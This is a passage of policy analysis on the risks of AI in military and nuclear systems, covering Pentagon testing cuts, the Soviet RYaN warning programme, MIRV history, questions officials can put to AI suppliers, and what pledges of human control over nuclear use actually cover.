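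The Pentagon has had fewer independent testers since May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at DOT&E, its operational testing office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows the office's authorised civilian posts falling from 89 to 30 in June, then rising to 45 by January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the starting figure as 126. Posts for space and strategic warfare fell from 14 to 3 and then rose to 9, but the office lost its directorate for policy and emerging technologies. It oversaw 173 programmes in 2025, down from 265 a year earlier, although some of the dropped programmes had finished testing or been cancelled.

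Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. GAO did not identify any such weapon. DOT&E judged 62 per cent of tests adequate in the 2025 fiscal year, similar to previous years, but that year ended only four months after the cuts began. In some of the weaker tests, testers examined a version that did not represent the one in the field.

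Oversight of AI in particular is also thin. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. That month, the division in charge of its responsible-AI policy had filled 3 of its 10 posts, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that in a GAO survey, officials from three of ten AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after fielding, although some of the projects were at an early stage.

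Hegseth has defended faster fielding by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This can make sense for a cheap drone, since troops may lose more by waiting than by using an imperfect one, and they can report its faults within days. But for a model that interprets missile warnings, a fault that testing missed might first appear during a nuclear crisis.

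## Why developers overlook the effect on a rival

Even perfect testing would miss some of the damage a system can do to strategic stability, because that damage depends on what a rival believes and does. A rival that expects to lose 30 of its 100 launchers to an attack that uses a launcher-tracking program has little reason to launch quickly, while one that expects to lose 90 may switch to launch on warning. The code and the test results are the same in both cases, so even an engineer who fully understood the program could not tell which would happen without knowing about the rival.

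### How the question gets lost

Armed forces buy a system against a list of requirements for the task it must perform. The convoy-protecting drones imagined earlier would be tested on whether they could detect submarines at a certain range, stay at sea for a set number of weeks, and keep false contacts below a certain rate. The buyer would not think to require that the drones avoid making a rival doubt the safety of its missile submarines, and a contractor would struggle to show that they met such a requirement.

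The US program FORGE is a real system that raises the same issue. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* reports that FORGE uses machine learning to process data from early-warning satellites, which makes the satellites more sensitive and lets them track missiles for longer. Longer tracks help to confirm an attack, but they could also help missile defences to intercept a rival's retaliation. A requirement for sensitivity covers only the first use, so developers who work to it may overlook the second.

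People inside a programme also have little reason to raise the subject. According to the same article, a programme manager's main concern is to protect the programme from competitors for the same funding, so the manager's reports are usually at least cautiously optimistic. The manager may also believe them, because people demand less evidence for welcome news than for unwelcome news.

Secrecy can keep engineers and nuclear specialists from sharing what they know. The engineers may not know which of a rival's forces matter most to its nuclear planning, while the specialists who do know may not be cleared to learn what the software can do. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews several studies of secrecy in the early nuclear age. In one, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can severely damage deliberation inside an organisation. In another, Ord describes how Soviet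 spies defeated the security of the American bomb project. A rival could therefore learn of a new capability before the owner's nuclear planners do.

Many military AI tools begin as civilian products. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that private experts are good at technology but less proficient at geopolitical strategy, and that states often struggle to foresee the military uses of a civilian advance. Suppose a company writes software that recognises the same lorry on different motorway cameras, so hauliers can trace late deliveries. An intelligence agency could use it to link successive sightings of a missile launcher, one of the hardest steps in tracking. Nobody at the company would have had reason to think about launchers. Tighter government control might catch such cases, but Johansen and Kruck expect it to reduce the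 expertise that made the company useful.

A dangerous capability may not exist until somebody connects several harmless ones. One office buys software that finds vehicles in satellite images, a second buys drones that can follow a vehicle, and a third gives a conventional missile a radio link so it can change target in flight. Each system passes its own review. A later software update lets the three exchange data, and the military can now hunt nuclear launchers, although no office proposed this. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* compares AI to the shipping container, a steel box that transformed trade by giving ships, cranes and lorries a common standard. A review of the box alone would not have predicted its effect on trade.

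### RYaN and the reports it asked for

In May 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, secretly launched RYaN (VRYAN in some sources), an effort to foresee an American first strike. The name comes from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes how it worked, largely from East German files. Officers abroad watched for signs of preparation, such as the amount of blood in blood banks, activity in the White House car park, and the treatment of the most important documents in the US National Archives. By May 1986 the catalogue of these signs had 292 indicators, and the Stasi, East Germany's security service, reported that 226 of them could be covered to some degree.

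A computer was meant to help combine the evidence. According to a declassified American report quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, the KGB's model used a database of over 40,000 weighted elements. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, described a large model in the defence ministry that calculated the balance of forces between East and West. It is unclear whether these were the same program.

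Gordievsky also said that officers had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. The reports then alarmed Moscow, which demanded more. Suppose that in an ordinary month each of the 292 indicators has a 10 per cent chance of looking suspicious, so about 29 do. Headquarters then orders its officers to include doubtful cases, which raises the chance to 20 per cent and the number to about 58. A program with a baseline of 29 would report a sharp rise in danger, although nothing in Washington had changed. If headquarters responded by ordering a closer watch, the number would rise again. The program's arithmetic might be flawless. Nobody would find the mistake by examining the computer, because it is in the order to the officers.

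In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. It was part of a series of exercises that included radio-silent flights bringing 16,000 troops to Europe. During Able Archer itself, participants put on protective suits and used a new format for nuclear messages. All of these would have matched indicators in the KGB's later catalogue. The American planners did not know what Moscow was counting as signs of an attack, so they could not have avoided them.

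Historians dispute how much harm RYaN did. Schwartz and Horowitz link it to the Soviet war scare of 1983. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) argues that RYaN was then little more than an early research project, and that the story of a near-war is wrong. *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024) agrees, reasoning that a system not yet in operation could hardly have reported an attack. Miles also quotes Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later Soviet leader, who told the head of the Stasi in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one.

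Nate Jones, who wrote part of *Forecasting Nuclear War*, takes the danger more seriously. He cites Gordievsky's recollection of urgent telegrams during the exercise, which suggested that a countdown to a first strike might have begun. He also found that a KGB deputy director was worried in August 1984 about "the problem of not getting deceived" by the indicators. But the Stasi did not begin collecting in earnest until 1985, and Jones had no RYaN report from November 1983.

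There is better evidence for the reporting loop than for the computer. By February 1983 the KGB's London office had orders to look for signs of an attack, but there is little evidence that a working computer model influenced Soviet leaders that year. The loop was also hard to stop. Schaefer and colleagues found that monthly reports on the danger of a surprise attack continued until April 1989, well after the two sides had agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles.

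### Accidents that superiority cannot deter

Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, thinks such mistakes are one of the harms of seeking military superiority. In CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018), he accepts that better technology can strengthen deterrence against attacks, but deterrence does not prevent accidents. Rivals also tend to copy new technology soon after it appears, and he expects them to have lower safety standards and less money for safety.

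Each new system then has more foreign ones to interact with. Doubling the number of automated systems from ten to 20 roughly quadruples the number of pairs to test, from 45 to 190. Danzig concludes that progress towards superiority will probably increase the risk of losing control, and that keeping a human in the loop is of "little and declining benefit". In an interview for Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018), he said that the people who make these mistakes are often quite smart, but that the technologies are too complex and opaque for anyone to understand fully.

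The argument shows that superiority is different from security, but not that superiority makes a country less secure overall. Danzig himself says that nobody can reliably estimate the risk of accidents, so nobody can weigh it against the gain in deterrence.

The sociologist Charles Perrow had earlier given a general reason to expect accidents of this kind. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that they are unavoidable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, small faults can combine in ways that neither designers nor operators foresaw. In a tightly coupled one, one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in. Perrow called these accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they follow from the way the system is built.

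As Paul Bracken pointed out in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), two nuclear rivals can form one such system between them. If each side's sensors monitor the other's forces, an alert on one side sets off warnings on the other, which may respond with an alert of its own. Neither military designed the combined system or can test it.

Scott Sagan found that safeguards added to prevent failures can also cause them. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he searched the records of American nuclear forces for accidents and near-accidents. During the Cuban missile crisis, the air force turned a radar at Moorestown, New Jersey, towards Cuba to provide extra warning. On 28 October 1962 its operators reported a missile heading for Florida. They had been running a test tape of an attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for a real launch.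 The false alarm would not have happened without the extra safeguard. NORAD's test message was also a source of false warnings in June 1980. Sagan found, too, that backups can hide faults and encourage people to run a system closer to its limits.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station, all of which had far fewer accidents than Perrow's theory might suggest. In what became known as high-reliability theory, they attributed the good record to constant training, overlapping checks, leaders who put safety first, and a willingness to let junior people act. For example, even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's deck can stop a landing. Supporters can also point out that no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident, and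 that the false alarms of the Cold War did not lead to war.

High-reliability theory is a good guide to preventing malfunctions, and perhaps unauthorised actions, but it helps less with unforeseen effects. An aircraft carrier's crew improves because it lands planes every day and sees at once when something goes wrong. Crises between nuclear-armed states are rare, and a government may never learn how close its rival came to attacking. The rival's officers also belong to a different organisation, which doesn't train with the government's own forces or report its mistakes to them.

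### When safety work brings deployment forward

Under competition, even successful safety work can increase risk. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues (2022) in which investing in safety can increase the danger by encouraging states to deploy less mature systems sooner.

Suppose a government plans to retire a system in ten years, and each year of service carries a 2 per cent chance of a serious incident. If engineers need three more years before fielding it, it will serve for seven, and 100 such systems would cause about 14 incidents. A new safeguard then cuts the yearly chance to 1.8 per cent, which reassures the government enough to field the system after one year. It now serves for nine years, and 100 such systems would cause about 16 incidents, so the total risk has risen even though each year of use is safer.

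If the safeguard had halved the yearly chance to 1 per cent, the total would have fallen to nine incidents even with the earlier date. The break-even rate is

2 × 7/9 ≈ 1.56 per cent.

Safety work that brings the yearly chance below this figure reduces the total risk despite the two extra years. If something else, such as a budget or a law, sets the date, any reduction in the yearly chance lowers the total risk. The example is therefore an argument only against treating a modest safety improvement as a reason to hurry.

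It also counts only incidents that the safeguard can prevent. If the system is a tracker that frightens a rival, making it more reliable won't calm the rival, and fielding it earlier will frighten the rival two years sooner.

Stafford and colleagues find that competition is particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. A state with a five-year lead can spend a year on testing and still be first, but a state with a six-month lead would fall behind its rival. An official in the second state who asks for more time to study the rival's reaction is asking to lose the race, perhaps over a danger that nobody can measure.

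### Several warheads on one missile

In the best-documented case, the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), officials foresaw the effect on the rival and their government went ahead anyway. MIRVs let one missile carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles, one per silo, and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 100 destroys about 80 silos and has no missiles left, while its victim keeps about 20.

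With three warheads per missile, the attacker needs only 67 missiles to send two warheads at every silo. If misses are independent, it destroys about 96 silos. The attacker still has 33 missiles with 99 warheads, and the victim has 4 missiles with 12. Either side can do this to the other, so each loses less than before by striking first (a lower F) and more by waiting (a higher S).

Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, uses American archives to show that many people foresaw the danger. Robert McNamara and the State Department opposed the MIRV programme in the 1960s because they expected the Soviet Union to follow. In January 1968 McNamara pointed out that accurate MIRVs on the heavy Soviet SS-9 missile could destroy American Minuteman missiles in their silos. In 1969 Gerard Smith, the head of the US arms control agency, proposed that both countries "stop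 where we are". His agency calculated that 400 SS-9s with eight warheads each could send 3,200 warheads at the Minuteman force.

Senator Edward Brooke asked President Richard Nixon for a moratorium on tests. Carl Kaysen, Kennedy's former deputy national security adviser, asked a Senate committee whether weapons were determining policy. Two members of Henry Kissinger's staff came to support Smith's plan, even though Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, was trying to prevent a ban.

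These people combined the weapon's accuracy and number of warheads with the number of silos on each side, and asked what the Soviet Union would build next. None of them needed to inspect the weapon in detail. A system's effect on a rival may not be visible from the system alone, but it was not hard to find for people who looked at both sides.

The United States deployed MIRVs from 1970 partly because extra warheads could overwhelm the missile defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. MIRVs also increased American firepower cheaply while the number of land-based missiles stayed at 1,054. Michael Krepon adds in *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009) that Kissinger saw them as a counterweight to the 200 to 300 new missiles the Soviet Union was deploying each year. Nixon wanted to preserve the American lead in technology, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a ban.

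The White House proposed a MIRV ban in April 1970 to satisfy Congress, but required on-site inspections that it knew Moscow would reject. Moscow responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment that still allowed testing, which suited the Soviet Union because it had not yet tested any MIRVs. Nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have accepted Smith's plan, because Nixon forbade him to present it.

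*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* uses MIRV as an example of the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that a new weapon will bring a lasting advantage because the rival will find no answer. American policymakers assumed their lead in miniaturisation would last a generation, but the Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974, on larger missiles that could carry more warheads.

That December, Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided MIRVs. Krepon doubts the first remark, because in July 1970 Kissinger had sent Nixon a memo about the threat to American missiles once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. Kieninger reports that in June 1972 Kissinger warned senators against putting "a premium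 on striking first". In the same briefing he said he was confident that the American lead in warheads would last for the term of the new arms agreement.

The memo suggests that Kissinger understood the problem and had other priorities, although his regret seems to imply that he had not understood it. Ignorance did play some part, since he and Nixon misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up. The danger may have been smaller than the warnings implied. Neither side's MIRVs could destroy the other's submarines at sea, and Podvig later concluded from Soviet records that Soviet missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to threaten most American silos.

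Lyndon Johnson's decision on missile defence in 1967 had a similar cause. He knew that a race in defensive weapons could damage relations with Moscow, as his CIA director had warned him. But he also expected "a helluva political crisis" if he built nothing while the Soviet Union built defences. After Soviet leaders put off arms talks, he approved a small system called Sentinel, which Kieninger says was meant to placate the public and the military.

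In both cases, a president would have taken the blame for restraint immediately, while the danger from going ahead would appear years later, perhaps under another president. Delay also made the MIRV problem harder to undo. American officials thought they could verify a ban on flight tests from a distance, using satellites or radar, but once a country had finished testing, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile carried. The best time for a ban was therefore before the first tests in August 1968, when people could only predict the danger.

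In August 1972 Brooke wrote to Nixon about first strikes. An internal White House memo, *Brooke Letter* (1972), explains why he received only an interim reply. The staff who had drafted a full answer were "obviously very concerned about the implications of first strike", but the president's advisers on Congress did not want to irritate Brooke in the week he was due to give the keynote speech at the Republican convention.

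## What policymakers need to understand about a system

Senator Brooke asked the right question about MIRVs and the White House put him off, but officials who fund or approve AI systems often don't know what to ask, even when people are glad to answer. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists hosted more than 60 specialists in Washington to discuss AI and nuclear weapons. Its account of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), reports that participants repeatedly observed that policymakers often understand current models too poorly to write precise rules, while developers understand nuclear operations too poorly to anticipate how their systems might behave in a crisis.

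To close this gap, officials could ask seven questions that would expose many of the dangers described so far. None requires them to read code or know how to build a neural network.

### A tool for finding missile launchers

Suppose a nuclear-armed state's defence ministry wants to buy a program that searches satellite and drone images for a rival's missile launchers. The rival has several hundred launchers for conventional missiles, which could wreck the state's airfields early in a war, and 60 for nuclear missiles. Both kinds are large lorries that look similar from above. The ministry wants to find only the conventional launchers, but the program finds both. An official who has to decide whether to approve the purchase asks the people responsible for it seven questions.

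| Question | Evasive answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where in the chain does it sit? | "It is not part of nuclear command and control." | "Strike planners get its list. So does the database that nuclear planners use." |
| What happens if it is wrong, and how soon would anyone know? | "An analyst checks every detection." | "If it labels a nuclear launcher as conventional, we might find out only after a strike, from the rival." |
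| How often do its alarms prove false? | "It is 99.9 per cent accurate." | "In the last trial, 40 of every 100 objects it flagged were ordinary lorries." |
| What does it share with its backups? | "Two independent satellites confirm each sighting." | "One model reads both satellites' images, so a decoy that fools it once will probably fool it twice." |
| What has nobody tested it on? | "We tested it on two million images." | "Snow, wartime decoys, the newest launchers, and nearly all nuclear launchers outside their garrisons." |
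| Can its users switch it off without going blind? | "It has an off switch." | "In a drill without it, our analysts found a third as many launchers." |
| What will a rival see, and what might it infer? | "The program is purely conventional." | "It will see the drones and the new missiles, and will probably assume we are hunting its nuclear force." |

All seven evasive answers could be true, so an official who checked only for false statements would miss them.

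### Working through the answers

Nobody plans to connect the launcher program to nuclear command, but its output could still inform nuclear decisions. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official who wrote a background paper for the Washington meeting, reports that machine learning already helps with much of the first sorting of American satellite images. Much US targeting, both nuclear and conventional, relies on those images. Shanahan warns that people making nuclear decisions may not know that AI has shaped the information in front of them. He wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. A rule limited to generative AI would not cover the launcher program, which is not generative.

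The Federation of American Scientists calls the gradual spread of a tool into more sensitive decisions "function creep". It suggests firebreaks, which would require an agency to complete a new review, run new tests and get new authorisation before using a support tool for a riskier purpose. For the launcher program, the official could require separate approval before any other office receives the list.

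The program can make three kinds of error, each discovered differently. If it mistakes a lorry for a launcher, a drone inspecting the wreck will probably show this within the hour. If it misses a launcher, the ministry may find out when a missile hits an airfield. If it labels a nuclear launcher as conventional, the wreck may look just as expected, and the rival will know before the ministry does. Long thinks machine learning may reduce errors like the one that led the United States to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. That is plausible for a building, but a launcher has no fixed address that somebody can check.

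Accuracy is a poor guide to false alarms because of the base-rate problem. The official should also ask how many of the launchers labelled conventional are really nuclear. Suppose 5 out of 250 are, so the label is right 98 per cent of the time. If planners strike 50 of the 250, chosen at random, they have about a 68 per cent chance of hitting at least one nuclear launcher.

The ministry's human backup is weaker than it looks because analysts who examine only the images the program has flagged can reject false alarms but will never find a launcher it missed. To judge any backup, the official needs to know where it gets its data. Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that an AI system combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the NORAD false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic training scenario contains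 everything a real attack would. But the outcome would have depended on which data the system received. The satellites and radars showed no attack that morning, so a system that read them directly could have exposed the mistake, while one that read NORAD's processed data would probably have repeated it.

Testing a system on a large set of images shows how high its failure rate is likely to be only in the conditions those images cover. Two million summer images provide little evidence of how it will perform in snow. No supplier can list every untested condition, and an official should end the meeting if a supplier claims there are none. A supplier can list what the test images contained, and the official can then ask military planners which conditions in their war plans the images don't cover.

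Two years after the purchase, the ministry may have moved most of its image analysts to other work, and the rest will be out of practice. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) warn in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* that heavy users of AI tools can become "deskilled" in this way. An officer who then suspected that decoys had fooled the program would have to choose between bad information and almost none. Regular drills without the program would preserve some of the skill and show the official how much was left.

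The rival can't observe the ministry's intentions, so an assurance that the system is "purely conventional" will not reassure it. If the supplier added a filter to delete nuclear launchers from the list, the program would first have to recognise them. The ministry would then be better able to find nuclear launchers than before, and the rival would have only the ministry's word that the filter was on. Limits on hardware are easier to verify. If the ministry bought missiles with too short a range to reach the nuclear garrisons, the rival's intelligence services could probably confirm it.

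The official might still approve the purchase, because the threat to the airfields is real. But these answers would justify buying the shorter-range missiles, keeping the list away from nuclear planners, and putting a nuclear specialist among the analysts who check each target.

### What "human in the loop" leaves open

Officials often respond to worries about such a program by saying that a human will stay "in the loop", which usually means that a person must approve an action before it happens. Lin gives an example of how little this can guarantee. Software processes all the satellite and radar data without human involvement and sends the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. The leader makes the decision, so a human is technically in the loop, but the leader knows only what the software has supplied. Lin adds that the loop clearly includes the decision to launch, but may or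 may not include the assessment of warning data or the choice of targets.

The phrase becomes useful once somebody specifies how much time the person has, what information they can see, and whether they can refuse.

Suppose that in a crisis the launcher program flags 240 objects an hour and the ministry has four analysts, so each analyst has one minute per object. If a proper check takes five minutes, the ministry needs 20 analysts to check every object, and the four it has can properly check only 48 an hour. With four analysts, the ministry can either strike fewer targets or check them less carefully. Policymakers can't tell which it would do from the statement that "an analyst checks every detection".

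An analyst who sees only a cropped image and a score of 97 per cent can do little except agree. The wider image, earlier sightings of the same vehicle and a map of the nuclear garrisons would help, although secrecy rules might keep the map from the analyst. Leaders can have the same problem. Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative and report a concern about "good decisions based on bad information". One interviewee pointed out that a language model can produce a detailed, polished briefing instantly. A president might take the polish as evidence that experienced staff had thought the matter through.

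Long shows how far a machine's role can grow without removing the human. American presidents have a binder of reference material for nuclear decisions, known as the Black Book. An engineer could put its pages on a tablet, then add links to databases. The next version might use the president's searches to guess what he wanted but did not know how to ask for, and a later one might recommend courses of action. The president still makes the decision in each case, so every version would satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop. Long considers each step potentially reasonable but probably riskier than the one before.

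Authority to refuse is the hardest of the three to establish. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe Stanislav Petrov's handling of the 1983 false alarm as disobedience. They ask whether military AI could permit such disobedience and, if not, whether anyone should build it. The obstacle to refusing may be a routine reporting rule rather than an order. If analysts have to justify every rejection to a colonel but never an approval, they will approve doubtful cases. Testers can measure this by slipping known fakes into the stream of detections. If the analysts approve 90 out of 100 fakes, they offer little protection.

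Lin prefers the phrases "meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither has an agreed definition, but he thinks they at least direct attention to what the human is supposed to do.

### Three published frameworks

The Washington meeting produced a rule to "specify the function, specify the system, specify the human role" before judging the risk. Participants sorted nuclear uses of AI into eight groups, including weapons research, maintenance, planning and the direction of nuclear forces. Long considers planning, which includes targeting, among the safer uses, and says machine learning in targeting has not produced risky results so far.

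By that standard the launcher program looks fairly safe. But its good record is weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis if a nuclear-armed rival believed that machine-sorted images had exposed its launchers. The same Federation of American Scientists report warns that AI may weaken some countries' second-strike capability. An official who classified the program by its function alone could miss this risk, because the rival would care less about the program's purpose than about what else the program could find.

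Lin offers six conditions that make a use of AI less risky:

- mistakes have minor consequences
- civilian companies are pursuing something similar
- people have time to review the output
- someone can check the output against a clear truth
- the rest of the system can work without the AI
- safeguards can limit the worst results of a failure

The more of these conditions a use meets, the stronger the case for it. Lin does not combine them into a score, because they measure different things. The launcher program clearly meets only the second. It meets the third if planners use it to prepare target lists days ahead, but not if they use it to track moving vehicles. On the fourth, people can usually find out whether an object was a launcher, but may never learn whether its missile was nuclear.

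Lin's test therefore supports caution, but a better program could meet more of its six conditions and still frighten the rival, because none of them covers what a rival will infer. Lin wrote the conditions for the risks a state creates for itself by using AI badly. He deals separately with AI that threatens another state's forces, such as a system that attacks satellites in a conventional war and thereby threatens the nuclear forces that depend on them. He also advises officials to look at the whole nuclear posture. A false warning, for example, is more dangerous in a country that leans towards launch on warning because its silos are vulnerable.

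The third framework is Ioana Puscas's map of risks in *AI and International Security*, written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Half of the map covers risks from the technology, including safety failures, cyber attacks on AI systems, and mistakes in how people use them, and the other half covers miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons. Puscas stresses that the first kind of risk can lead to the second. A launcher program that works perfectly and still leads to escalation also fits clearly on her map. The map is less useful for deciding on a purchase, because she designed it as groundwork for talks between governments and did not rank the risks.

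*Converging Risks* (2026), a second report from the Federation of American Scientists, gives policymakers five questions to ask about any AI proposal. The most useful here is whether evidence about a risk will arrive in time to change course. The ministry might not learn how the rival had reacted until three years later, after buying hundreds of missiles to go with the program.

*Converging Risks* also uses a formula in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. If AI raised each factor by half, the risk would more than triple. The formula is harder to apply to the launcher program, because the threat comes partly from the rival's fear of the program.

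All these frameworks treat "AI and nuclear weapons" as too broad for a single verdict, and give the people who use a system as much attention as the software. They disagree most about what governments can achieve together. Lin thinks nobody could verify an agreement to limit AI in nuclear forces, so states should rely on restraint in their own programmes. Puscas's map is meant to help governments find confidence-building measures, and the Washington participants favoured small steps of that kind. The disagreement is limited, since Lin welcomes informal talks and objects mainly to relying on limits that nobody can check.

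Long and Lin also disagree about warning systems. Long expects the risk of an AI false alarm to be modest compared with the risk from the present semi-automated system, while Lin worries that AI could give leaders false confidence. Neither supports his view with the error rates an official would need to choose between them.

### Training and technical staff

The Institute for Security and Technology's Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator trains mid-career nuclear specialists by giving them direct experience of AI tools and the people who build them. The first 26 participants, named in *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (April 2026), came from the US military, civilian agencies, national laboratories and elsewhere. The institute chose them from more than 100 applicants.

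Other programmes bring technical people into policy. In *IGCC Postdoc Dominic Brennan Talks Nuclear Reactors, Algorithms, and Emissions*, Brennan (2025) describes his move from nuclear engineering to a University of California fellowship in technology and security. The fellowship brought four new fellows to Washington in September 2025.

It is too early to know whether the accelerator's graduates make better decisions. Short courses in general give some reason for concern, because people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. The institute could test its own course fairly cheaply. It could choose at random among equally qualified applicants, then give both the trained and the untrained group a supplier's briefing with several evasive answers and count how many each group caught. With 26 people in each group, the test would detect only a large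 difference.

Exercises let officials practise with a system before they depend on it. In an exercise for the launcher program, organisers might feed it decoys halfway through or switch it off without warning. Shanahan calls exercises "crucial, yet insufficient", because no current simulation can reproduce the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

Legislatures have sometimes employed their own technical staff. The US Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until 1995, when it closed the office to save money. In 1988 the office studied the Reagan administration's planned missile defence and judged that there was a significant probability of catastrophic failure the first time anyone used it in a real war. This was a clear judgement about something nobody could test. It is hard to show that it changed policy, since Congress kept funding the programme, though at less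 than the president requested. Congress's auditors at GAO now do some similar work, and the British Parliament has had its own science office since 1989.

The Federation of American Scientists wants government agencies to have enough expertise to evaluate claims about AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances. Shaw and colleagues recommend a national commission on innovation in nuclear security. A commission can study a problem for a year or two, but checking suppliers' later updates takes permanent staff. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division was short of permanent staff in early 2026.

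Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, argue that AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control research because neither diplomats nor inspectors yet have tools for checking what a model will do. They describe how experts solved a similar problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

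The paper also cites the Pugwash Conferences, which have brought scientists from rival countries together since 1957. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued that such contacts influenced Soviet policy on nuclear tests and missile defence. These precedents are good evidence that scientists can help, but weaker evidence that they should lead. AI researchers know little about nuclear operations, which was half of the problem the Washington participants described.

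### Do officials need knowledge or good advisers?

An official who oversees dozens of programmes cannot master the technology in any of them. Such an official arguably needs competent, honest advisers far more than technical knowledge, and a short technical course might only give them the confidence to overrule those advisers. The history of MIRVs supports this view. Nixon went ahead with them despite clear warnings from his own government's experts, and more technical training would probably not have changed his mind.

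But an official still has to choose the advisers and decide between them when they disagree. The people who know the launcher program best are its supplier and the manager whose budget depends on it. The official can use the seven questions to test these people as well as the program. Someone who volunteers that the model's training data included no snow is probably more trustworthy on other subjects than someone who repeats that the model is 99.9 per cent accurate. To see why the second answer is evasive, the official needs some statistics, which would take perhaps an afternoon to learn.

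No single adviser could answer all seven questions, either. The supplier's engineer knows that the program detects nuclear launchers, but may not know that those 60 vehicles are most of what the rival expects to survive a first strike. A nuclear analyst knows how much the 60 launchers matter, but may never have heard of the program. Both could give honest, expert advice and still miss the danger, unless an official had asked them both what the rival would see.

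## Human-control pledges, incident channels and other limits

An official who asks good questions can stop one country from fielding a dangerous system. Governments have also promised to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, agreed on ways to report accidents to one another, and adopted rules for their own forces. Each measure addresses only some mistakes, and a rival can check some of these measures much more easily than others.

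| Measure | Mistake it mainly addresses | Who accepts it | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Malfunction or unauthorised action at the point of launch | Seven of nine nuclear-armed states, in varying words | Almost nothing |
| AI-incident channel | Unauthorised action | United States and China | Whether anyone answers |
| Rules for encounters at sea | Malfunction and unforeseen effect | United States with Russia, and with China | How ships and aircraft behave |
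| Shared warning centre | Malfunction | United States and Russia, for about two weeks | What the screens show |
| Separate nuclear and conventional forces | Unforeseen effect | Each state for itself | Bases and missiles, but few command links |
| More time to decide | Malfunction | China and India, typically, in peacetime | Whether warheads are on launchers, if inspectors can visit |
| No AI in named functions | Malfunction | United States, in part | Almost nothing |

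### Pledges of human control

In 2021 a US commission on AI, led by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, recommended restricting AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk that when he suggested such a promise at the White House that year, Pentagon officials found it odd and asked why anyone would use AI that way. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review nevertheless committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. France and the United Kingdom adopted versions of this commitment the same year, and the three countries included it in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

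In November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on the issue at the White House, would not call this an agreement. He still considers it a success that both governments published the same sentence after the meeting, because China rarely makes commitments on nuclear policy.

The 2024 Biden-Xi sentence is narrower than the American one because it covers only the decision itself. The American sentence also covers "informing" a president's decision, which arguably includes a model that merges satellite and radar data, although having an officer read the model's output might be enough to satisfy the pledge.

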